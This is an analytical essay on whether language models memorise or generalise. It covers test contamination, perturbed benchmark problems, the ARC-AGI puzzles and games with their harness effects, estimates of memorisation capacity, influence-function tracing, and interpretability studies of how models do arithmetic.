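Most tests of language models are lists of questions with published answers. They easily end up in training data, because anyone can download them and the same questions reappear in papers, forum posts and translations. Suppose 40 of a test's 100 questions were in a model's training data, and the model gets 38 of these right but only 30 of the other 60. It scores 68 per cent, although it got only half of the unseen questions right.

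Developers can delete exact copies of test questions from the training data, but reworded versions are harder to find. They can also train a model on thousands of questions written to resemble a popular test. Although the model has not seen the real questions, the test then no longer measures how well it handles unfamiliar problems.

Keeping test questions secret helps prevent contamination. In October 2026 the firm Artificial Analysis revised its index of model ability to include many secret and deliberately ambiguous tasks. The scores of Chinese open models fell by tens of per cent overnight, according to *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě*, an article in the Czech newspaper Hospodářské noviny. Contamination would explain the fall, but so would a weakness at ambiguous tasks, since the revision added secrecy and ambiguity at the same time.

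Researchers can also alter a known problem so that a memorised answer is no longer correct, or invent tasks unlike anything likely to be in a model's training data.

### Changing the details of known problems

Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues took the first approach in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). In each of 11 tasks, they changed an assumption that people normally take for granted. One task was two-digit addition, which they also set in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8 and "10" means nine. The sum 27 + 62 is 89 in base 10 but 100 in base 9. In base 9, 7 + 2 makes nine, so you write 0 and carry 1, and then 2 + 6 + 1 makes nine again, which is written 10.

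GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, was almost perfect at arithmetic in base 10 and much worse in base 9. To check that it understood the instruction, the researchers also asked it simpler questions, such as which number comes next in a given base. The models they tested did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which hardly anyone uses. How common a base is would make no difference to a system that applied the carrying rule with a different base. But the models usually scored well above zero on the altered tasks, so they had not just stored answers.

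People also find base 9 harder than base 10. A fair comparison would give them unlimited time, and someone who understands carrying would then get most of the base 9 sums right.

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 word problems from GSM8K, a popular collection of school mathematics questions, into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. GPT-4o's accuracy fell only slightly, from 95.2 to 94.9 per cent, while the worst-affected model lost 9.2 percentage points. Stored answers can't account for much of GPT-4o's score, because they would have been wrong for the new numbers.

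Adding irrelevant remarks to the problems reduced accuracy more than the previous changes did, by 17.5 points for OpenAI's o1-preview and by as much as 65.7 points for a smaller model. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, since small kiwis still count, but some models subtracted the five. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were copying reasoning steps from their training data rather than reasoning logically. A narrower explanation is that the models relied on the shortcut of using every number, which usually works because nearly every number in a school problem matters.

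Early in 2025, in *MATH-Perturb*, Kaixuan Huang and colleagues made 279 competition questions harder by rewriting them so that the original method of solution no longer applied. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 16 points lower on the rewritten questions, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking about 13 points lower. The researchers noticed models using a familiar method without checking whether it still worked, which is memorisation in Chollet's wide sense of storing a procedure.

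These drops are poor evidence about the models of 2026. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem about networks of points and lines. If so, the model can't have memorised the solution, because none existed, though it may have combined methods that mathematicians already knew. Such a model may still be misled by an irrelevant detail, such as the size of a kiwi, but results from 2024 don't show whether it is.

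Altered problems also stay close to their originals. They can show that a model depends on a familiar wording or method, but passing them shows only that it can do school mathematics with the details changed. To test anything broader, researchers need tasks for which nobody has taught the model a method.

### Puzzles meant to be new

Chollet designed his ARC puzzles for this purpose. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, with up to 30 × 30 cells and ten colours. A rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In a puzzle that Willison describes, the grid contains some single blue squares and some rectangles. The test-taker has to draw a line between the blue squares and turn every rectangle it crosses blue.

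The puzzles require only what Chollet calls core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist and can be inside one another. Every puzzle has its own rule, so a stored answer to one does not help with the next, and each gives too few examples for ordinary statistical learning. Chollet and Mike Knoop founded the ARC Prize Foundation to run competitions on the puzzles. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how programs did on the 2019 set, now called ARC-AGI-1. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20 per cent by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 a team reached 53.5 per cent with test-time training, in which a network keeps adjusting its settings while it works on each puzzle.

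Language models did worse than these specialised programs. GPT-3 scored 0 per cent in 2020 and GPT-4o scored about 5 per cent in 2024, although OpenAI had made its models much larger in between. At the time, these scores supported Chollet's view that language models work by memorising and interpolating.

### Chollet changes his verdict

On 20 December 2024 the foundation announced results for a preview of OpenAI's o3, which writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. On 100 puzzles that the foundation had not published, o3 scored 75.7 per cent with six samples per puzzle and 87.5 per cent with 1,024. The first result cost about $26 a puzzle and the second about $4,560, compared with roughly $5 for a person.

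Chollet wrote ARC Prize's analysis, *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). He called the result "a genuine breakthrough" and accepted that o3 could adapt to tasks it had never encountered. He said he could only guess how it did so, but suggested that o3 searches through many possible chains of reasoning, using another model to evaluate which ones look promising, to build a new program for each puzzle. He thought earlier models could only retrieve programs they had already stored.

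Chollet therefore changed his verdict because of o3's performance, before anyone outside OpenAI knew how the model worked. This partly answers Patel's complaint that Chollet could describe any success as interpolation. Chollet's claim that these systems couldn't adapt to novelty implied that they would score poorly on ARC, and he acknowledged that this prediction had failed for o3.

He still maintained his claim about ordinary language models, writing that "architecture is everything" and that nobody could have got these results by giving GPT-4 more computing power. That claim has held up reasonably well. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the latest models without any such reasoning at test time still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026.

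The evidence for his change of mind was weaker than it looked, because OpenAI had trained the preview on 75 per cent of the puzzles in ARC's public training set and ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training. Six months earlier, Chollet had told Patel that he would need to know how developers had achieved a high score before he drew conclusions from it.

The foundation also tested o3 on 400 puzzles that had been public for years. With six samples, o3 scored 82.8 per cent on these, 7.1 points more than on the unpublished ones. The gap should have been much larger if o3 had mostly been recalling published solutions, and with only 100 unpublished puzzles, it could even be due to chance. However, o3 could still have learned the kinds of rule that ARC uses by training on many similar puzzles.

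The same analysis also gives a reason for caution about the test itself. By then, a combination of many low-compute competition programs could solve 81 per cent of ARC's private puzzles, though few people would credit that combination with understanding.

### How a new test becomes familiar

The foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It has the same format as the first set but needs longer chains of reasoning, and a typical puzzle takes a person about 300 seconds instead of 30. Chollet had predicted that o3 might score under 30 per cent on it, even with a lot of computing power.

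o3's actual score on ARC-AGI-2 was 3.0 per cent. The forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* reports that people averaged 60 per cent, and that at least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts. The 3.0 per cent is not directly comparable with o3's 75.7 per cent on the first test, because that score came from a preview, not the version OpenAI released. The foundation also ran the released version at a medium setting, because the high-compute versions mostly timed out or failed to respond.

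Scores then rose quickly. By the end of 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6 per cent at $2.20 a puzzle, according to ARC Prize (2025). The best entry in that year's competition, which had to run on a tight budget, scored 24 per cent. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, identify the year's main theme as the "refinement loop", in which a system proposes a solution to a puzzle, checks it and uses the result to improve the next attempt. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a score of 95.0 per cent for its new model in *GPT-6 Astra*.

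The foundation doubts that scores like these reflect only a better ability to adapt. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could train for the puzzles without seeing the secret ones:

1. The developer asks a model to invent puzzles in the style of the public ones.
2. The model tries to solve them, and a program checks the answers.
3. The developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers.
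4. The developer repeats this until the model has practised on millions of puzzles.

A secret puzzle will then probably resemble several the model was trained on, so the model has much less to work out. The foundation believes this has happened with both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not the developers intended it. Its main example is Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The test represented colours only as numbers and never mentioned ARC, but the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours ARC assigns to those numbers.

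This shows that Gemini's training data included material about ARC and that the model recognised the format. It doesn't show that Google trained the model on millions of similar puzzles, because the colour code appears in ARC's public software and in other people's programs for solving the puzzles. The foundation's suspicion is reasonable but unproven, and only the developers could confirm it or rule it out.

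A pass in 2019 would have been strong evidence that a system could work out unfamiliar rules. If the suspicion is right, a pass in 2026, after years of public examples, might show only that the system had practised this kind of puzzle thoroughly. Solving the secret puzzles this way would still count as generalisation, since they were not in the training data, but it would be close to what Chollet calls local generalisation.

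### Games without instructions

The puzzles in ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, are small games on a 64 × 64 grid. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, but gets no instructions and isn't told how to win. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and introduces the basic mechanics, and later levels combine these with new ones.

The designers checked more exactly than before that each game was new. They took two programs that each solve one game and compared their combined length with that of a single program that solves both. If the single program is less than half the combined length, the games are probably too similar. For instance, if two games need 400 lines of code each but one program of 350 lines can solve both, the designers would treat them as variations on one idea. The check applies Chollet's idea that shared knowledge shortens a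 program. It compares the games only with one another, so it doesn't measure how different they are from whatever a company used in training.

Of the 135 games, 25 are public. *Schema* (2026), a paper on an AI system that explores such games, reports that the foundation keeps 55 for tests it runs itself and 55 for competitions. It also reports that a system earns credit for each level it completes, with later levels counting for more, and loses credit if it takes more actions than people did. The penalty is quadratic, so taking twice as many actions as people leaves about a quarter of the credit.

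The foundation reports that people can solve all the games. The best AI system at the launch scored 0.50 per cent by the paper's revised figures, or 0.26 per cent according to the announcement by ARC Prize (2026). Newer models did little better in the following weeks. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. Such scores understate what the models could do, because the penalty means that a model that completed several levels clumsily would earn almost nothing for them.

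*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the puzzles, reports that a small network that was not a language model and learnt by trial and error scored 12.58 per cent in a preview in July 2025. The preview used different games, so this score isn't directly comparable with the language models' results.

In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on one version of ARC-AGI-3 and 99.9 per cent on another. On the second, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline is the median for players who finished a level, so it excludes those who gave up. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that the designers were wrong to expect AI systems to keep needing far more actions than people even after they could finish the games.

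Counting actions captures only part of what Chollet meant by efficiency in acquiring skills. It measures how much experience of a new game a system needs, but not the thinking between moves or what the system learnt in training. The 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, while the human testers cost about $13 for each game they attempted.

### A model and its software

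Astra's two scores came from two different harnesses, the software that shows a game to the model and passes its moves back. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. With the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from earlier moves, and if the record of the game gets too long, the software condenses it. The table gives Astra's scores at each reasoning-effort setting.

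| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The choice of harness affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra with no reasoning in OpenAI's preferred harness scored 34 points higher than Astra with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. The article also corrects TNW's earlier coverage, which compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large improvement.

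OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness in July. It found that Sol's scores tripled when the software kept the model's reasoning and condensed long records. With these settings, Sol completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first.

The Standard harness gives a fairer comparison between companies' models because it treats them all alike. But the Provider Adapter is closer to the conditions for the human players, who remembered what they had been thinking a minute before. ARC Prize now reports both figures, saying that they are useful for different questions.

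The o3 results raised the same difficulty, since the score depended on whether o3 produced six samples or 1,024. A statement such as "GPT-6 Astra generalises to new games" therefore omits the essential fact that the model passed or failed with a certain amount of search, memory and money. The criterion has to apply to the model and these resources together. Finding out what the network can do by itself requires a different test.

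### Astra's notes

Astra's notes from the Standard harness are relevant to Chollet's distinction between behaviour and world models. One note, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", records that the player is at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west. Other notes list where the controls are, what each one does and the order in which to use them. The foundation calls these "compact symbolic world models".

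Astra's notes fit the stricter meaning of "world model" fairly well, since they track the state of a game and the rules by which it changes. Researchers could read them without a probe. The notes probably also affected Astra's play. In the Standard harness they are all a model carries from one request to the next, so a plan that spans many moves has to be recorded in them.

In separate runs, Astra could write and execute code. For a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program for finding routes, then added others for combat and for moving patrols. It also wrote one that compared its predictions with what happened. This resembles Chollet's description of how people understand things, by building mental models and debugging them. It doesn't show that every system needs explicit models to do well at such games. Because Astra scored 96.7 per cent with no reasoning, it is unclear how much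 it depended on such models when it could keep more of its context.

### Is it still memorisation?

*ARC-AGI-3*, whose authors include Chollet, argues that reasoning models depend on their training more than their scores suggest. It says that they work well where the underlying model knows a lot about the subject and developers can check answers exactly, as in mathematics and programming. On this view, developers now train models on chains of reasoning that suit particular kinds of task, rather than on the answers to particular tasks, so what the models memorise is larger and more abstract.

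The argument explains why models improved so much faster at programming than at tasks without clear answers. But the paper goes too far when it describes people's ability to reason, unlike that of models, as not bound by knowledge of a subject. A doctor reasons much better about symptoms than about chess positions. People also need familiar parts to make sense of a new situation, as Chollet himself says in his kaleidoscope hypothesis.

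Astra's results appeared after the paper. They are hard to explain by stored solutions, because the games were unpublished and each had its own mechanics, but easier to explain by stored methods for exploring games. Both of the paper's conditions could hold for ARC-AGI-3, since software can generate simple games and check whether a player has won. A developer could train a model on thousands of such games, using the 25 public games as examples to imitate. It is unclear from the foundation's account whether OpenAI did so.

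If it did, Astra would have learnt a general way of investigating small games, and would still have had to discover the rules of each one. Calling this memorisation is unhelpful, because the word would then cover most human expertise, including that of a person who has played a lot of video games. It would be just as unhelpful to call it understanding without saying what Astra understands. The result supports the claim that Astra can work out short, turn-based games with fixed rules and goals, usually in fewer moves than people need. The foundation stresses that the games are closed-ended and lack the complexity of the real world.

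A critic who thinks Astra has only memorised a larger kind of unit should be able to name in advance some tasks that it will fail. Otherwise, Patel's complaint applies again.

### Moving the goalposts

Each time an AI system has done well on an ARC test, the foundation has produced a harder one and said that the result did not amount to general intelligence. Critics say that this keeps changing the standard. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the gap between AI and people in similar terms, as "definitionally a moving target".

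The charge is partly unfair. Work on ARC-AGI-2 began in 2022, long before o3, and the foundation had already started on ARC-AGI-3 when o3 was announced. Chollet had told readers in advance that ARC was not a final test of general intelligence. It is consistent to say that failure shows a serious lack and that success shows only a little, just as failing to lift a chair shows that someone is weak but lifting it doesn't show that they are strong. He also changed his description of the systems that passed, which someone who was only protecting a conclusion would have avoided.

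But a series of tests like this can never end in a positive verdict unless someone says what would count as enough. In December 2024, Chollet wrote that general intelligence will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for regular people but hard for AI. This is a usable standard, although it depends on how thoroughly and imaginatively people look for such tasks.

The foundation's plans after Astra fit that standard badly. It is considering how to test whether AI systems can improve themselves and produce open-ended innovations, neither of which ordinary people find easy. If the next ARC test measures these abilities, a failure might reveal something important about AI, but it would not be the kind of gap Chollet said he was looking for.

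## Evidence from inside large models and from their training data

Even a test as varied as ARC-AGI-3 can't include every game that someone might invent, so any verdict on how broadly a system generalises goes beyond the cases that people have tried. If a system passes 3,000 randomly chosen tests without a mistake, we can be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than about once in 1,000 cases from the same source as the tests. That bound doesn't apply to cases from other sources, which are the ones that matter for broad generalisation.

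This leads to a practical objection to the generalisation criterion. Someone who knew how a system worked could predict what it would do in cases that nobody had tested. For example, there are 10⁴⁰ pairs of numbers with up to 20 digits, which is too many to test. But an engineer who knows that a system adds column by column only has to check its 200 stored results and make sure that it carries and moves to the next column correctly. She then knows that it will add every pair correctly.

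Researchers have no explanation as complete as that for a large language model, but they can measure how much it stores, trace its answers to training documents and work out some of the steps it uses to calculate.

### How much a model can store

Researchers usually test for memorisation by extraction, in which they give the model the beginning of a passage from its training data and see whether it continues word for word. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) object in *How much do language models memorize?* that a match doesn't prove memorisation. A model told to repeat "cat" 1,000 times will produce a long, exact string without having stored it, and a model that can add will correctly complete a sum from its training data without needing to have memorised the answer.

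They propose a definition that uses compression. A model that gives a text the probability *p* lets someone encode that text in about −log₂ *p* bits, so the better the model predicts the text, the shorter the code. To separate memorisation from generalisation, they bring in a reference model, which stands for general knowledge of what such texts are like. If *H* is the length of the shortest code for a text *x*, then

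unintended memorisation of *x* = *H*(*x* | reference) − *H*(*x* | reference, model).

The difference is zero if the reference already predicts the text as well as the model does.

To measure how much a model can store, Morris and colleagues trained small models on random strings, which contain nothing to generalise from. Each string had 64 symbols drawn from a set of 2,048, so each symbol carried 11 bits and the whole string 704. If a trained model gives every correct symbol a probability of one half, the string can be encoded in 64 bits using the model's predictions, which means that the model has stored the other 640. The researchers increased the number of strings until the total stored stopped rising. For models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters (adjustable settings), the total levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million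 bits, enough for some 36,000 strings.

That figure is a lower bound, because training may not find the settings that store the most. Doubling the precision of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. Estimates also vary between studies. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, had earlier arrived at about 2 bits per parameter for models that saw each invented fact 1,000 times. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the method of Morris and colleagues with random labels instead of random strings, and got only about 0.8. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which tries to infer the undisclosed sizes of models from their factual knowledge, uses a range of 2 to 4.

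Even the higher estimates of capacity imply that large language models can't store all their training text. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold 28.8 billion bits, or about 0.002 bits per token. It can't have kept more than a tiny fraction of the text, unless the 3.6-bit figure is badly wrong for a model 400 times larger than the largest in the random-string experiment.

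But even a model that can store only a tiny fraction of its training data has far more capacity than it needs to memorise a test. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could store more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks. The answers to a few hundred test questions would take up almost no room, so measuring capacity can't replace checking for contamination.

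With real text, the models memorised individual passages until they reached their capacity, then began to learn patterns that many passages share. When the training collection was large and contained no duplicates, the models completed passages from it no more often than passages they had never seen, so all the successful completions in that setting came from generalisation. A model that recites a famous speech may still have memorised it, because developers' training collections often contain many copies of such a speech.

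The definition also has a weakness. For the experiments with real text, Morris and colleagues used reference models trained on all of the smaller models' texts and more. If the reference model has also memorised a passage, the formula counts the smaller model's memorisation of it as generalisation.

The researchers used their measurements to predict how well someone could tell whether a given text was in a model's training data from how confidently the model predicts it. They chose amounts of training data that should lead to scores of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 0.55, 0.71 and 0.96, and one with 124 million scored 0.53, 0.66 and 0.98. The middle prediction was noticeably too high, but the scores followed the predicted pattern. This test concerns what a model has seen, though, and a total in bits can't show whether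 the model has stored a list of sums or a method for adding.

### Tracing answers to training documents

Researchers could measure how a document affected a model's answer by retraining the model without that document and comparing the results, but retraining a large model is too expensive to do more than a few times. Influence functions estimate the outcome without retraining. They compare the direction in which the document pushed the model's parameters during training with the direction that would make the answer more probable. The document gets a positive score if the directions agree and a negative score if they conflict. The calculation also accounts for how strongly the rest of the training data constrains the parameters.

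Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied this method to two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They asked each model 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest in the world, and 40 simple mathematics questions. The mathematics questions involved calculating a two-step expression such as (7 − 4) × 7, finding the slope of a line through two points, or solving an equation for *x*. They then ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on each answer.

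For the factual questions, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55 per cent of questions with the smaller model and 30 per cent with the larger one. For the mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4 per cent and zero. A lack of documents containing the answers doesn't fully explain this difference. For 13 of the 20 two-step calculations, the researchers found the answer to at least one step, such as 7 − 4 = 3, in lower-ranked documents.

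The influential documents for mathematics tended to demonstrate a method. For each of the 20 slope questions, the larger model's 100 most influential documents included some that showed how to calculate a slope, either as a formula or as computer code. A document that helped with one slope question usually helped with the others too, even though the numbers differed. This was not true of most pairs of factual questions, or of most control questions, which looked like the mathematical ones but required no reasoning.

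Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models applied procedures they had learnt from many documents, rather than retrieving their answers. This is evidence that the models had not just stored examples. Chollet could accept every figure, however, because the study describes almost exactly what he thinks language models do, and he counts a stored procedure as memorisation too.

It also suggests a way to test Chollet's view, which would answer Patel's complaint about unidentified templates. For the slope questions, Ruis and colleagues found 20 documents that could have supplied the template. If someone traced a model's success on a supposedly new task to the most influential documents and found nothing similar among them, that would be evidence against Chollet's explanation.

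This problem would not be decisive, because this kind of search can miss relevant documents. Ranking documents for one question takes about as much computing as training on them, so Ruis and colleagues used a sample of 2.5 billion tokens, a small part of what such models train on. The models may have relied on particular answers in rare documents outside the sample. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely for such basic arithmetic, and the relevance of the documents they found supports their view. They also left out the later stage of training that teaches a model to follow instructions, and ignored changes to the attention layers, which move information between words.

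The researchers tested the influence scores in a separate experiment, removing the highest-scoring documents from a model's fine-tuning data and training it again. Accuracy fell much further than when they removed the same number at random, so the scores do identify documents that affect accuracy. But the main study covered only kinds of mathematical problem that the models got right at least 80 per cent of the time, so it helps to explain those successes but gives little idea of where the learnt procedures stop working. Outsiders usually can't repeat the study on commercial models.

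### How language models do sums

To find out where a procedure stops working, researchers have to know what the procedure is. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for the procedure that four language models, including Meta's Llama3-8B, use to answer problems such as "226 − 68 =" without written working.

First they identified the parts of the network that mattered:

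1. They ran a model on 226 − 68, whose answer is 158, and on an unrelated problem such as 21 + 17, whose answer is 38.
2. They ran the first problem again, but replaced the activations of one component with those from the second problem.
3. If 158 became less probable or 38 more probable, the component played a part in the calculation.

In Llama3-8B, the identified components accounted for 96 per cent of the model's performance on problems it answered correctly. In each of the later layers, about 200 units, or 1.5 per cent of the layer, made nearly all of the layer's contribution.

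Most of these units respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. One responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and makes all the answers in that range more probable. Others respond when the first number is even, for example. No single unit has to identify the answer, because several units together can narrow the options to one. If one unit favours results from 150 to 180, another favours results that end in 8, and a third favours results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, only 158 fits all three. Nikankin and colleagues call the collection a "bag of heuristics", the same phrase that students used for the local rules in Othello-GPT.

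They tested this account by switching units off. When they switched off all the units for one pattern, accuracy on problems that fitted the pattern fell from 95 per cent by an average of 29 points, and accuracy on other problems fell by less. They could also identify the important units for a problem from the numbers in it. Switching off those units lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number of units whose patterns didn't fit the problem.

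In another model, Pythia-6.9B, the rules built up gradually across saved copies, starting from the earliest copy that could do arithmetic well. They did not replace an earlier method, whereas the circle method did in the network that grokked modular addition.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers described a simpler division of labour in one of the company's Claude models, which adds numbers along parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the answer and another computes its last digit. For 47 + 36, an estimated range of 79 to 88 and a last digit of 3 leave 83 as the only possible answer.

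Whether this counts as memorisation depends on what a model has to store. Nikankin and colleagues write that the models use "neither robust algorithms nor memorization", but they also describe the mechanism as a combination of many memorised rules. These statements are compatible. With numbers up to 1,000, about 26,000 subtractions have a result between 150 and 180, so the unit for that range can't be storing one example or a few close variants. It stores a rule, which is enough for memorisation in Chollet's sense.

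The mechanism is harder to call an understanding of arithmetic. Someone who understands addition sees that longer numbers can be added the same way, with more columns, but a rule about results between 150 and 180 is useless for results in the millions. The parallel paths have a related problem, because the estimate of size must always be accurate to within about ten, although the last digit is equally easy to find for numbers of any length. The estimate therefore needs an accuracy of about one part in ten for an answer near 100, and one part in 100,000 for an answer near a million. Both mechanisms fit Freeborn's idea of fractured understanding, in which many local rules take the place of a few general ones.

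A model with only such mechanisms should therefore become unreliable as numbers get longer. Nikankin and colleagues did not test this prediction, because they used only numbers that the models read as a single symbol. They warn that models that read one digit at a time might work differently. The prediction applies only to immediate answers, because a model that writes out its working can add column by column, whatever mechanism it uses for each step.

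The researchers tried to explain why Llama3-8B got some problems wrong within the range they studied. They suspected that these problems matched too few of the model's rules, but in a sample of 50 problems it got right and 50 it got wrong, the ones it got wrong matched more rules on average. The rules that applied to those problems did push slightly less strongly towards the correct answer. Even knowing which answers were wrong, and with one of the most detailed accounts of a skill in a large model, the researchers could only weakly explain why the model failed on some problems and not others.

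### Three kinds of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, are more optimistic about what such research reveals. They take understanding to be a grasp of how things are connected, and distinguish three kinds according to what a model connects:

- Conceptual understanding connects the different forms in which one thing appears, such as the names, descriptions and pictures of a bridge.
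- State-of-the-world understanding connects things with facts about them, and can include keeping track of changes.
- Principled understanding connects many facts through a compact procedure that generates them, so that the model no longer has to rely on the facts it memorised.

Their main example of conceptual understanding comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. Individual units in such a model usually respond to many unrelated things, so Anthropic's researchers trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the model's activations as a combination of a few "features" chosen from a very large set. One feature became active for the Golden Gate Bridge, whether the input was a picture or a description in any of several languages, and reached its highest values only for that bridge. When the researchers fixed this feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model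 about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge, which shows that the feature affects what the model writes.

For the other kinds of understanding, Beckmann and Queloz rely heavily on small networks. Othello-GPT, with its internal board, is their example of a model that tracks a changing state of affairs. The network that adds on circles is their best example of principled understanding, because it replaced a memorised table with a rule that covers every case.

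Beckmann and Queloz also cite procedures in large models. One, in Claude 3.5 Haiku, detects when a line of text is about to end by comparing the number of characters written so far with the length of the line. Arithmetic is a less convincing case. They point to evidence that large models, like the small network, represent numbers on circles of several frequencies, but Nikankin and colleagues regard this as only part of a more varied mechanism, made up of hundreds of overlapping rules, that still gets some sums wrong. Such a collection of rules is hardly a compact procedure, so it falls short of principled understanding by Beckmann and Queloz's own standard.

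That result is compatible with their view, because they expect a model to contain both crude and sophisticated mechanisms. They recommend asking which mechanism handles a particular task instead of how to classify language models in general. This is a better question than whether "the model" understands, but it makes the findings hard to generalise. Finding a feature for a bridge, for example, is not evidence about how the same model handles subtraction.

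Their account is also closer to Chollet's than it first appears. They distinguish crystallised understanding, which a model acquires in training, from fluid understanding, which would let it find a new principle for an unfamiliar kind of problem. The circle method is crystallised because it stops changing when training ends. For fluid understanding, they turn to ARC, a behavioural test.

### Predicting cases that nobody has tried

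Defenders of the generalisation criterion can repeat their answer to Searle, that inner workings matter only because of the behaviour they produce. Beckmann and Queloz partly support this reply, because one advantage they claim for principled understanding is that it also works in new cases.

Critics can accept the reply and use it against the criterion. If behaviour in all cases matters, and people can test only a few, they need other evidence about the rest. Test scores may not provide it, since Reizinger and colleagues showed that models that do equally well on familiar text can behave differently on unusual prompts. On this view, defenders of the criterion need to look inside a system to learn how it will behave in untested cases, at least where failures are rare or serious, or where the available tests resemble the training data.

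This counter-reply is right in principle, and the example of column-by-column addition shows why. But people can also remedy sparse testing by devising more varied tests, without looking inside the model. ARC-AGI-2 exposed a serious weakness in o3 before anyone outside OpenAI knew how the model worked, and no one had predicted the result by studying its internals.

Internal evidence can play the role critics want only if the account of the mechanism is nearly complete. An account that covers 96 per cent of a model's performance on problems it gets right may still omit whatever causes a rare failure. Researchers also need to know that the same mechanism will operate in untested cases. For example, according to Beckmann and Queloz, Nanda's group found that Othello-GPT seemed to rely less on its internal board in the last moves of a game, perhaps because simpler rules are enough when few squares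 are empty. Someone who had studied only the earlier moves would have expected the network to keep relying on the board until the end.

The predictions confirmed in these studies are more modest than the objection requires. Nikankin and colleagues correctly predicted which units a model's answer to a new problem would depend on, and Ruis and colleagues correctly predicted which documents' removal would most harm a model's performance. Neither group used its findings to forecast how well a model would do on a kind of task that nobody had tried. For arithmetic, researchers could make such a forecast by using the rules they have found in a model to list the longer sums it should get wrong, publishing the list and then running the test.
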